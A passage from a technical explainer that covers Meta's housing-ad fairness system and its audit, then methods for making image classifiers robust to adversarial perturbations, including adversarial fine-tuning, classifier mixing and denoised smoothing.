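Meta also met slightly lower targets for advertisements shown at least 300 times. Guidehouse had already verified compliance for the last four months of 2023, the first period under the final targets. However, Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse checks Meta's arithmetic using totals that Meta supplies, and it receives no information about costs.

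Meta announced plans to extend the system beyond housing in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), and later did so voluntarily for employment and credit advertisements. Court oversight was due to last until June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department, and Meta's commitment to the housing targets ran for the same period.

### Reach and cost

Imana and colleagues found that Meta could meet these targets without improving anyone's access to housing advertisements. Suppose that the eligible audience is half women and half men, and that an advertisement has 600 showings to women and 400 to men. Either adding 200 showings to men or removing 200 from women would bring the variance to zero. The settlement also counts showings rather than people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. The advocacy group Upturn (2025) repeated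 this example in its explanation of the system.

Small and large advertisements also count equally towards the targets. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of showings. If housing advertisements follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most showings unadjusted. Imana and colleagues describe this as a loophole but do not claim that Meta uses it.

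To measure the system's actual effects, researchers ran each advertisement twice, once labelled as housing, which turns the system on, and once without the label. Meta may reject unlabelled housing advertisements, so they used six for other products and services: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each audience had 30,000 people from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white women and men. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. Running the six advertisements with three different audiences, and testing race and sex separately, gave 36 pairs of runs.

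Without the system, the variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 tests. With it, the variance was below 10% in all of them and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 tests without the system. The researchers couldn't observe the eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of advertisements run with the system on. This assumes the system works, and it makes the remaining variance look smaller. The findings on reach and cost don't depend on that estimate.

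Turning the system on reduced the number of different people who saw an advertisement by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.0%. These figures largely measure the same loss, because a fixed budget reaches fewer people when the cost per person rises. The versions with and without the system ran on separate audiences to avoid bidding against each other, so competition from other advertisers may explain some of the difference in any single pair.

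Imana and colleagues examined how the system changed each group's reach for the hair product advertisement, which Meta delivered mostly to Black users and women when the system was off. In four of the six pairs, both groups lost reach. In a fifth, one group lost a lot without a matching gain for the other. This is direct evidence of levelling down in a deployed system, but it comes from one small advertisement unrelated to housing.

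Black users received 60–65% of the hair-product advertisement's showings without the system and 43–44% with the housing label. With the employment and credit labels, their share was 55–60%, much closer to the unadjusted result. Meta had no legal duty to meet the housing targets in those two categories.

To test whether the loss of reach was unavoidable, the researchers divided the $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of 36 further comparisons, each group's reach was higher than with Meta's system, and the cost per person was lower. Because the comparison was with Meta's system rather than unadjusted delivery, it doesn't show that equality can be achieved without reducing reach or raising the cost per person. Dividing the money equally also doesn't guarantee that the ad is shown equally often to each group.

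Imana and colleagues also recommend requiring that the total number of showings not fall. Applied to each group's reach, the same idea becomes a minimum-rate constraint:

minimise variance, subject to each group's reach ≥ its reach without the system.

If the budget is fixed and delivery is already efficient, reaching more people in one group without losing any in the other requires extra money or lower prices, so Meta might have to bear part of the cost. Meta would probably also have to divide the budgets itself, because the settlement bars it from offering housing advertisers options to target people by race or sex.

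## Fine-tuning a trained image model to resist attacks

Moving a model's cut-off gives little protection against an attacker who can alter its inputs, because the attacker can push the score past the new cut-off too. The usual defence is *adversarial fine-tuning*, which applies adversarial training to a finished model and usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### The training loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as two nested problems:

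minimise, over the weights, the average of [the highest loss that any allowed alteration of the image can cause].

The inner problem is to find the alteration of each training image that increases the loss most. The outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low on the altered images.

For the inner problem, they used *projected gradient descent* (PGD). Here the method climbs the loss instead of descending it:

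1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the attack limit ε.
2. Compute the gradient ∇L, which shows for every pixel value whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε from where it started, bring it back to the edge of the permitted range. This is the projection, written Π.
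5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, each round replaces x with

Π[x + α · sign(∇L)].

If pixel values run from 0 to 255, ε is 8 and α is 2, a value of 100 can rise to 102, 104, 106 and 108. If another step takes it to 110, the projection returns it to 108. The gradient may change after every step, and if its sign reverses when the value is 108, the next step lowers it to 106.

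The training algorithm then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image, as ordinary training does with the original. The next attack targets the updated weights. With five attack steps, each update takes about six times as much computation as an ordinary one.

PGD might stop at a low peak of the loss and miss a much more damaging alteration. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different alterations with very similar losses, so a single run usually found one about as damaging as many runs did. They also found that a network needs much more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify unaltered images.

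### Why clean accuracy can fall

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They used the same training loop, but trained their networks from scratch instead of fine-tuning finished ones. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 92.2% on unaltered images.

| Attack limit | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after ordinary training |
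|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

Mixing unaltered images into the training at 8/255 raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.6%. Adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when training data were scarce, especially on handwritten digits, but reduced it when there were more data.

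To explain the loss, Tsipras and colleagues constructed an example in which no classifier can do well on both measures. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label's only 51% of the time. But the average of the weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label's 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses the average is therefore more accurate than one that uses the reliable feature.

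An attacker can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. Shifting all the weak features towards the wrong label changes their mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and their average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

The conflict applies to every possible classifier, including those that combine both kinds of feature. Let e₁ be a classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose reliable feature is right, and e₂ its error rate on those whose reliable feature is wrong. Then

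clean error = p·e₁ + (1 − p)·e₂.

Take an attacked input whose reliable feature is right. Its weak features now follow the distribution of the opposite class, so it is indistinguishable from an unaltered input of that class whose reliable feature is wrong. The correct answer for the attacked input would be an error on the unaltered one, so the classifier gives it with probability e₂. By the same reasoning, the probability is e₁ when the reliable feature is wrong. A cleverer attack could only lower the result, so

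robust accuracy ≤ p·e₂ + (1 − p)·e₁.

Since p is at least ½, the right-hand side is at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error. A classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ therefore has robust accuracy of at most

p/(1 − p) · δ.

With p = 0.95, the factor is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. To reach 99% clean accuracy, a classifier must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of the cases where the reliable feature is wrong, and 95% of attacked inputs look exactly like those cases. At 95% clean accuracy (δ = 0.05), the bound on robust accuracy is 95%, which a classifier achieves by using only the reliable feature.

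More data cannot remove this conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training of a linear classifier on this example gives the weak features zero weight, so the classifier loses information that is useful when nobody is attacking. They saw similar behaviour in linear classifiers of handwritten fives and sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to slightly informative pixels, while adversarial training ignored pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold.

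### Whether the conflict is inherent in real images

The classes in that example overlap, and the attack can shift each weak feature by the full distance between its class averages. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images are different. They searched four datasets for the most similar training images with different labels, measuring distance as the largest difference in any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures for the last two datasets leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images.

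| Dataset | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

If the attack limit is less than half the distance between classes, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is both accurate and robust. On CIFAR-10, an attacked image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any other, so the attack cannot change the label.

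This classifier requires knowing every image that a class could contain, which nobody does. Unseen images of different classes may also be closer together than those in the datasets, although Yang and colleagues did not find this in the test images they checked.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved a related result for classifiers that may divide the input space in any way. If the most accurate classifier has a smooth decision boundary, the best robust classifier's boundary is within a constant times ε of it, or within a constant times √ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary has corners. Their work supports Nakkiran's earlier argument that the conflict between robustness and accuracy arises from restricting the choice to simple classifiers.

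The theorem does not contradict the example from Tsipras and colleagues, because it assumes that the density of each class varies continuously, whereas the reliable feature in that example takes only two values. The theorem also gives a rate rather than a figure for any actual network. For finite data, the proof requires up to 1/ε³ᵈ training examples, where d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so that number would have thousands of digits.

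A classifier that is both accurate and robust may exist and still be very hard to learn. Yang and colleagues found signs of this in a network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. The network was both accurate and robust on its training images, correctly classifying 99.8% of them unaltered and about 93% under attack. On new images, these figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. An ordinary network correctly classified 93.8% of new images unaltered but none under attack.

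Yang and colleagues attributed the loss seen in practice to this poor generalisation and to training methods that leave the network's outputs too sensitive to small changes in the input. They combined TRADES, which penalises differences between the outputs for original and altered images, with *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it depends less on particular details. On SVHN, adding dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, with a stronger penalty, robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, but clean accuracy hardly changed and stayed nine points below that of the ordinary network.

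Part of the loss may also come from attacking some training images harder than necessary. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied images that a network normally classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack of a tenth of the usual strength. Weakening the training attack on these images improved clean accuracy with almost no effect on robustness, while weakening it on the other images made the network much less robust.

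Their full method also trains the network to respond consistently to blends of altered images. Like the networks above, theirs was trained adversarially from the start, not modified after training. Compared with standard adversarial training, the method raised a small network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.9% to 83.7% and its robust accuracy from 46.7% to 47.9%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, clean accuracy rose by 2.0 points and robust accuracy by 0.6. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy again improved by about half a point, but clean accuracy did not improve. Better training can therefore recover some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, but these gains are small compared with the usual loss of about ten points on CIFAR-10.

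### A budget for clean accuracy in place recognition

An operator who fine-tunes a model must still decide how much clean accuracy to give up. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) set that limit before their experiments began. Place-recognition models help robots and vehicles work out where they are. The model turns a camera image, the query, into a list of numbers called a descriptor, and a program looks for the closest descriptor in a database of photographs with known locations. The paper measures accuracy by *top-1 recall*, the share of queries whose closest match shows the right place.

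The study tested two released models, SuperVLAD and BoQ. An attacker who knew the weights and the database reduced their top-1 recall to 0.2% or less on all four test sets by changing each pixel of the query by at most 1/255.

Place recognition has no fixed classes, so the attack uses PGD to raise a score based on distances:

distance to the nearest photograph of the right place − distance to the nearest photograph of a wrong place.

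Once the score is above zero, the best match is wrong. The fine-tuning then minimises

clean loss + rank loss + ‖f(x′) − f₀(x)‖²,

where x is the original query, x′ the attacked one, f the model in training and f₀ a frozen copy of the released model. The clean loss is the one used to train the released model. The rank loss is high unless the attacked query is closer to a photograph of the right place than to the five most similar photographs of other places. Kira and colleagues used the least similar photograph of the right place for this comparison, which is the hardest version of the test.

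The last term, the *anchor*, pulls the descriptor of the attacked query towards the descriptor that the released model gave the unaltered query. The rank loss alone permits any rearrangement of the descriptors that puts the right place first, even one that spoils the matches for ordinary queries. The anchor makes resisting the attack nearly the same task as preserving the original descriptors.

Training began without attacks, and the attack limit then rose gradually to 4/255. This schedule follows *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025), which reports that a non-robust model adapts late and poorly when fine-tuned for robustness, and that raising the attack limit in stages helps.

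During training, Kira and colleagues regularly saved a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and tested it on 2,000 validation queries. They chose among the checkpoints by a budget:

maximise robust recall, subject to a loss of clean recall ≤ 5 points.

If no checkpoint met the budget, they kept the released model. For comparison, they ran plain adversarial training with the same attack and schedule, but without the anchor and with a simpler rank loss. Robust recall in the table is the average recall under attacks of 2/255 and 4/255.

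| Validation result | SuperVLAD | BoQ |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored method: robust recall | 47.3% | 55.3% |
| Anchored method: loss of clean recall | 4.6 points | 4.7 points |
| Plain training: best robust recall within a 5-point budget | No usable checkpoint | No usable checkpoint |
| Plain training: best robust recall within a 10-point budget | 21.7% | 28.7% |
| Plain training: loss of clean recall when it first beats the anchored method | 14.3 points | 13.0 points |
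| Plain training: highest robust recall | 56.1% | 58.3% |

Plain training exceeded the budget for lost clean recall by the first check, after three rounds of training. It had lost 9.5 points on SuperVLAD, compared with 2.2 for the anchored method. Removing only the anchor from that method also left no checkpoint within the budget.

The anchor's weight is fixed during training, so the budget only selects among the checkpoints that training produces. Still, the experiments give a rough idea of the trade-off between clean loss and robust recall. Doubling the anchor's weight reduced the clean loss on SuperVLAD from 4.6 to 3.7 points and robust recall from 47.3% to 44.3%. Near the 5-point budget, one more point of clean loss therefore came with about three more points of robust recall. Plain training added at most another 8.8 points of robust recall and at least 9.7 more points of clean loss,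 a much smaller gain per point lost. Repeated runs of the same recipe differed by up to 1.1 points, so these rates are approximate.

### When the budget fails on new data

The five-point limit held on the validation queries but not on most of the test sets. The table shows SuperVLAD's loss of clean recall in points. The "no attacks" column is for a copy of the model fine-tuned on the same data without attacks.

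| Test set | Anchored method | No attacks | Plain adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitts30k | 1.6 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| MSLS (same source as the validation data, different cities) | 9.4 | 2.8 | 22.7 |
| Nordland (changes of season) | 17.0 | 6.5 | 34.9 |
| SPED (changes of season and light) | 21.1 | 1.8 | 26.9 |

Fine-tuning on new data explains some of the loss in accuracy on unattacked images, but most of it comes from the training against attacks. Kira and colleagues advise operators to measure this loss on images from the place where they will use the model.

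On average across the test sets, the anchored SuperVLAD model had 71.9% clean recall, compared with 61.7% for the most robust checkpoint from plain training. Both had about 46% recall under attacks of 2/255, but at 4/255 plain training did better, with 32.0% compared with 22.8%. If every wrong match is equally bad, plain training is better only when attackers alter more than about 53% of queries at that strength. The released model had 84.2% clean recall and zero recall under attack. By the same calculation, it is better than the anchored model unless attackers alter more than about 35% of queries. Fine-tuning is therefore easiest to justify when a wrong match caused by an attacker does much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

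A defence can appear robust because it makes the gradient useless to the attack algorithm, even though damaging alterations to the image still exist. The researchers tested for this by giving the attack five times as many steps, or three restarts, and recall did not change. They did not try attacks that work without gradients, so some weakness may remain.

### Enforcing the limit during training

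A budget can also form part of the training problem. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, fine-tuned general-purpose image encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to use. They started from an earlier method, FARE, whose whole loss is the kind of anchor that Kira and colleagues later borrowed. To this they added a limit on how far the output for each unaltered image may drift:

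‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ‖f₀(x)‖².

With ρ = 0.1, the new output may differ from the old one by at most 32% of its length (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). A small auxiliary network estimates a separate Lagrange multiplier for each image. Training alternates between updating the encoder and updating this network. Penalising drift with a single fixed weight instead gave a worse trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

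When DINOv2, a widely used encoder, was fine-tuned with attacks of 8/255, its clean accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was 80.5% with the constraint and 69.4% without it. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was also higher with the constraint, at 21.8% against 16.0%. The constraint seems to have kept training away from poor solutions, since a constraint can't improve the best achievable robustness.

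The constraint limits drift in the model's outputs, which is only an indirect measure of accuracy. Khodabandeh and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP, an encoder that can match pictures to written descriptions of classes it was never trained to recognise, using attacks of 4/255. Its average clean accuracy on 13 other datasets fell from 64.0% to 50.2% with the constraint, and to 44.7% without it.

### Updating only a few weights

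Another way to stay close to the original model is to leave most of its weights unchanged. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) first ran one pass of adversarial training to find the weights with the largest gradients under attack. They then fine-tuned fewer than 5% of the weights and froze the rest. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for ViT-B, a network with 85 million weights, under attacks of 8/255.

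| What the fine-tuning changes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| All weights | 85.0% | 43.6% |
| Weights with the largest gradients under attack | 82.6% | 44.4% |
| Small added modules (LoRA, a common low-cost method) | 79.5% | 41.6% |
| As many weights, chosen at random | 52.3% | 11.9% |

Freezing the other weights did not protect clean accuracy, although the choice of which weights to tune clearly matters. The sparse method lost 2.5 points more clean accuracy than full fine-tuning and gained less than one point of robust accuracy. On a smaller network, it did worse than full fine-tuning on both measures. Changing a few important weights can alter every output, whereas the anchor and the drift limit act directly on the outputs.

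Kira and colleagues had tried freezing whole layers of SuperVLAD in short trial runs. Even with only four main blocks frozen, robust recall within the budget was at most 0.15%, compared with 35% when all the weights could change. The weights that matter for robustness may therefore be few but spread throughout the network. The practical benefit of the sparse method is lower memory use, which fell from 6.6 to 5.6 gibibytes on ViT-B. Training took just as long because the algorithm still has to compute gradients for all the weights.

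## Combining a standard and a robust classifier without retraining

An operator who has both an accurate network and a robust one can run both and combine their outputs, leaving their weights unchanged, instead of fine-tuning the accurate network and losing some of its accuracy. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tuned such a mixture by constrained optimisation.

### The mixing formula

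For an input x, the mixture gives each class i the probability

(1 − α) × gᵢ(x) + α × hᵢ(x),

where gᵢ is the standard model's probability for that class, hᵢ is the robust model's, and α is the weight on the robust model. The class with the highest total is the answer.

Bai had proposed this formula in an earlier paper, Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, which also explains why α must be at least ½. Suppose that an attack makes the standard model give a probability of 1 to a wrong class and 0 to the right one. The right class then has a total of α × h(right), and the wrong class has (1 − α) + α × h(wrong). The right class stays ahead only if

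h(right) − h(wrong) ≥ (1 − α)/α.

The left side can't exceed 1, but the right side does when α is below ½, so the robust model then cannot correct the error however confident it is. With α = 0.6, the robust model needs a lead of 0.67, and with α = 0.8 it needs 0.25. The argument works because probabilities, unlike raw scores, are bounded, so the standard model can add at most 1 − α to a wrong class.

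In a test with two small networks on CIFAR-10, the mixture's robust accuracy rose quickly around α = 0.5, from near zero to more than 30%, which was about two-thirds of what the robust network achieved alone. Clean accuracy fell much more slowly as α increased further.

### Why confidence matters

The mixture can gain more clean accuracy than it loses in robust accuracy because robust models tend to be more confident when they are right. Bai's papers measure confidence by the *margin*, the difference between a model's two highest class probabilities. The table shows average margins for the two small networks from *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). The attack was PGD with 20 steps.

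| | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, right answer | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Unaltered images, wrong answer | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Attacked images, right answer | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Attacked images, wrong answer | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The robust network's margin averaged 0.77 on its right answers under attack, and was usually large enough to outweigh the standard network's errors. On its wrong answers on unaltered images, the margin averaged 0.43, and was usually small enough for the standard network to overturn. The medians were even further apart, at 0.93 and 0.38. The standard network had the opposite pattern, with its highest margins on wrong answers under attack.

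Some invented probabilities close to these averages show the effect. Both photographs in the table show a cat, and α is 0.6.

| | Standard model: cat / dog | Robust model: cat / dog | Mixture: cat / dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1, unaltered | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.92 / 0.07 | 0.95 / 0.05 |
| Photograph 1, attacked | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.10 | 0.52 / 0.46 |
| Photograph 2, unaltered | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.27 / 0.70 | 0.56 / 0.42 |

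For the attacked photograph, the mixture gives "cat" 0.6 × 0.87 = 0.52 and "dog" 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.46, so it is right even though the standard model gives "dog" a probability of 1.00. For photograph 2, the robust model is wrong, but the standard model's prediction makes the mixture right.

The mixture can also misclassify an image that the robust model alone would get right. If a stronger attack on photograph 1 left the robust model with probabilities of 0.72 for "cat" and 0.22 for "dog", the robust model would still be correct, but the mixture would answer "dog", with probabilities of 0.53 for "dog" and 0.43 for "cat".

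### Maximising clean accuracy above a floor

Bai and colleagues try to widen the difference between the robust model's confident and unconfident answers. They apply a transformation M to its *logits*, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, and choose M and α together:

maximise clean accuracy of the mixture, subject to robust accuracy of the mixture ≥ r.

Solving this directly would require a new attack on the mixture for every candidate M and α, which would take a lot of computation. Several simplifications avoid these repeated attacks.

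The standard model's probabilities are first replaced with 1 for the class it chooses and 0 for every other class. Under attack, the standard model's errors already have margins close to 1, so this change hardly increases their influence. The mixture then gives the robust model's answer if the robust model's probability for that answer exceeds its probability for the standard model's choice by at least (1 − α)/α. Otherwise, the mixture gives the standard model's answer.

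They then make two assumptions:

- On unaltered images, the standard model is right whenever the robust model is right.
- The transformation never changes which class the robust model ranks first.

The problem becomes

minimise the share of the robust model's mistakes on unaltered images with margin ≥ (1 − α)/α,

subject to at least a share β of its right answers under attack having margin ≥ (1 − α)/α.

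The objective counts the mistakes that the standard model cannot correct. The constraint limits how many of the robust model's correct answers the mixture can lose, so β = 0.985 means the mixture should keep 98.5% of the robust model's robust accuracy. The new objective matches the original only if the robust model's margin is also unrelated to whether the standard model is right. The simplified problem involves only the robust model, so an operator can later replace the standard model without solving the problem again.

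The transformation has three parameters, c, p and s:

1. Rescale the logits for each image to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Add c, which is negative in practice, and apply GELU, a smooth function that brings negative numbers close to zero and hardly changes large positive ones.
3. Raise the size of each result to the power p, keep its sign, and multiply by s.

On CIFAR-100, the best values were c = −2.14, p = 3.57 and s = 0.612, with α = 0.986. The standard model can still decide the output with α this close to 1, because the robust model needs a margin of 1.4% to override it. If the robust model's two highest rescaled logits are 7.0 and 3.0, the transformation turns them into about 173 and 0.2, and the margin is practically 100%. If they are 3.3 and 3.1, they become 0.65 and 0.27. With the other 98 classes near zero, the top two probabilities are then 1.9% and 1.3%. The margin is only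 0.6%, so the combined classifier gives the standard model's answer.

The search for these values has four steps:

1. Attack the robust model once on about 1,000 images. Save the logits for the attacked images it still gets right and for the unaltered images it gets wrong.
2. List eight candidate values for each of c, p and s, which gives 512 combinations.
3. For each combination, compute the margins of the right answers under attack and find the level that a share 1 − β of them fall below. Setting (1 − α)/α to this level gives α.
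4. Choose the combination that leaves the fewest mistakes on unaltered images at or above that level.

α needs no separate search because the constraint always binds. If the mixture had robust accuracy to spare, a lower α would let the standard model correct more mistakes. The attack took about one hour for CIFAR-100 and three for ImageNet on a single graphics processor, and the rest took less than ten seconds on a laptop.

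The cut-off depends on only a few images. The robust CIFAR-100 model classifies about 430 of 1,000 attacked images correctly, and 1.5% of those is six or seven images. Fitting on 300 images still gave nearly the same result. With 100 images, 1.5% of the correct answers is less than one image, and the balance shifted toward clean accuracy, which rose from 82.8% to 85.1% while robust accuracy fell from 41.6% to 39.5%.

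### Results

For each dataset, Bai and colleagues paired the most robust model they could find on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, with a highly accurate standard model. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attack algorithms, which they adapted to the mixture. The attack limit on both CIFAR datasets was 8/255.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
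|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 98.50% | 0.00% |
| | Robust | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| | Mixture | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 91.38% | 0.00% |
| | Robust | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| | Mixture | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 86.18% | 0.00% |
| | Robust | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| | Mixture | 81.48% | 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, the mixture gained 7.86 points of clean accuracy over the robust model and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy, a ratio of about 9. The ratio was about 2.4 on ImageNet and 1.4 on CIFAR-10, where the clean accuracy of robust models is already closer to that of standard ones, so there is less to gain.

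The CIFAR-100 gain fits the simplified problem well. The standard model was 16.2 points more accurate than the robust one, and the chosen settings let it correct half of the robust model's mistakes. Half of that gap is 8.1 points, which is close to the measured gain.

The constraint required the mixtures to keep at least 98.5% of the robust model's accuracy on the CIFAR datasets and 99% on ImageNet, but they kept only 98.1% on CIFAR-10, 98.0% on CIFAR-100 and 98.2% on ImageNet. This is probably because the search measures margins under attacks on the robust model before it is transformed. When the researchers attacked the transformed CIFAR-100 model instead, meeting the same floor left 67% of its mistakes uncorrectable, compared with 50% in the original search. An operator with a strict requirement should therefore set β somewhat higher than needed, then attack the finished mixture to check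 that it meets the requirement.

If all errors are equally bad, the CIFAR-100 mixture beats the standard model when attackers alter more than about 17% of images, and it beats the robust model when they alter less than about 90%. On CIFAR-10, the mixture beats both when attackers alter roughly 5% to 59% of images.

The transformation accounts for much of the benefit. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, a mixture without it had 77.6% clean and 39.9% robust accuracy, compared with 82.8% and 41.6% for MixedNUTS. Mixing a standard network with one trained by TRADES, the penalty-based method, gave a better trade-off than training new TRADES networks with weaker penalties. A TRADES network built to match the mixture's size did no better than the original, so the advantage did not come from size alone.

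### What the mixture still requires

MixedNUTS needs no training, but it requires a robust model that has already been trained. It also runs two models on every input. Compared with the robust model alone, running both increased the computation per image by 25% on CIFAR-10 and 39% on CIFAR-100, and doubled it on ImageNet.

The standard model only has to return its chosen class, so it could be a vendor's service. Attacking the robust model normally requires its gradients, but an operator without them could reuse the values of c, p and s from a similar model. The best values were identical for two robust CIFAR-10 models, and those for a third differed only in p.

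When Bai and colleagues published in 2024, only one listed model was more robust than their mixture on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and two were more robust on CIFAR-10. Progress in adversarial training need not make the approach obsolete, because a better robust model can replace the old one in the mixture. For example, the training method that Wang, Ye and colleagues proposed in *Robust Alignment* (2026) could produce such a model. The operator would have to repeat the search and check that the new model is also more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

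### The two earlier versions

The original mixture used a fixed α and left the robust model's logits unchanged. In return for this simplicity, it came with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose that there is a known limit L on how fast each of the robust model's class probabilities can change as the input moves. Bai and colleagues proved that the mixture then gives the same answer for every alteration smaller than

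[α × lead − (1 − α)] / (2αL),

where the lead is the robust model's margin on the original image. With a lead of 0.9 and α = 0.6, this radius is about a quarter of the robust model's own. With α = 0.9, it is 88%.

The next version, called adaptive smoothing, let α vary with the input. When an attack targets the standard model, the robust model is more reliable, but an attack on the robust model often does little harm to the standard one. A fixed α cannot suit both cases, so Bai and colleagues trained a third network to set α for each image and kept the two classifiers frozen.

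The third network gives an attacker another target, and the mixture's robustness depended heavily on the attacks used in training. In a CIFAR-100 test, the robust model alone had 37.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. After training against a PGD attack that did not account for the third network, the mixture had 40.0% accuracy under that attack but only 23.5% under AutoAttack. Training against stronger attacks raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 32.9%. Its clean accuracy was then 80.9%, compared with 69.2% for the robust model.

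With the same two CIFAR-100 classifiers as MixedNUTS, adaptive smoothing reached 85.2% clean and 38.7% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was about two points higher than that of MixedNUTS, and its robust accuracy was about three points lower. It also required extra training and slightly more computation per image.

### Denoised smoothing: a proven radius without a robust model

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, start from a single standard classifier and need no robust one. Their method builds on *randomised smoothing*, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small alteration to the original can change the vote only slightly, so a large enough majority guarantees the result. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top class wins a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up wins p₂, then the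 answer stays the same for any alteration with straight-line length (L2) below

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is 0.64 on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. In practice the defender estimates the shares from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than certainty.

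Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so the majority vote over noisy copies of an image is narrow or wrong. Salman and colleagues therefore put a *denoiser*, a network that removes noise, in front of the frozen classifier. They trained it to restore the original image, to preserve the label that the classifier gives the original, or both. When they couldn't access the classifier's internals, they trained the denoiser with other classifiers as stand-ins. They used this version to protect the commercial image services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

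The table shows results for a standard ImageNet classifier. *Certified accuracy* is the share of images classified correctly with a proven radius at least as large as the one stated. Figures in brackets show clean accuracy.

| | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier, no denoiser | 4% (12%) | 0% (0%) |
| Denoiser, no access to internals | 31% (56%) | 12% (34%) |
| Denoiser, full access | 33% (60%) | 14% (38%) |
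| Classifier trained on noisy images | 52% (70%) | 39% (62%) |

A larger radius requires more noise, which is why clean accuracy with full access fell from 60% to 38%. Training the classifier itself on noisy images gave much higher clean and certified accuracy than avoiding retraining did. Each prediction also requires running the classifier many times.

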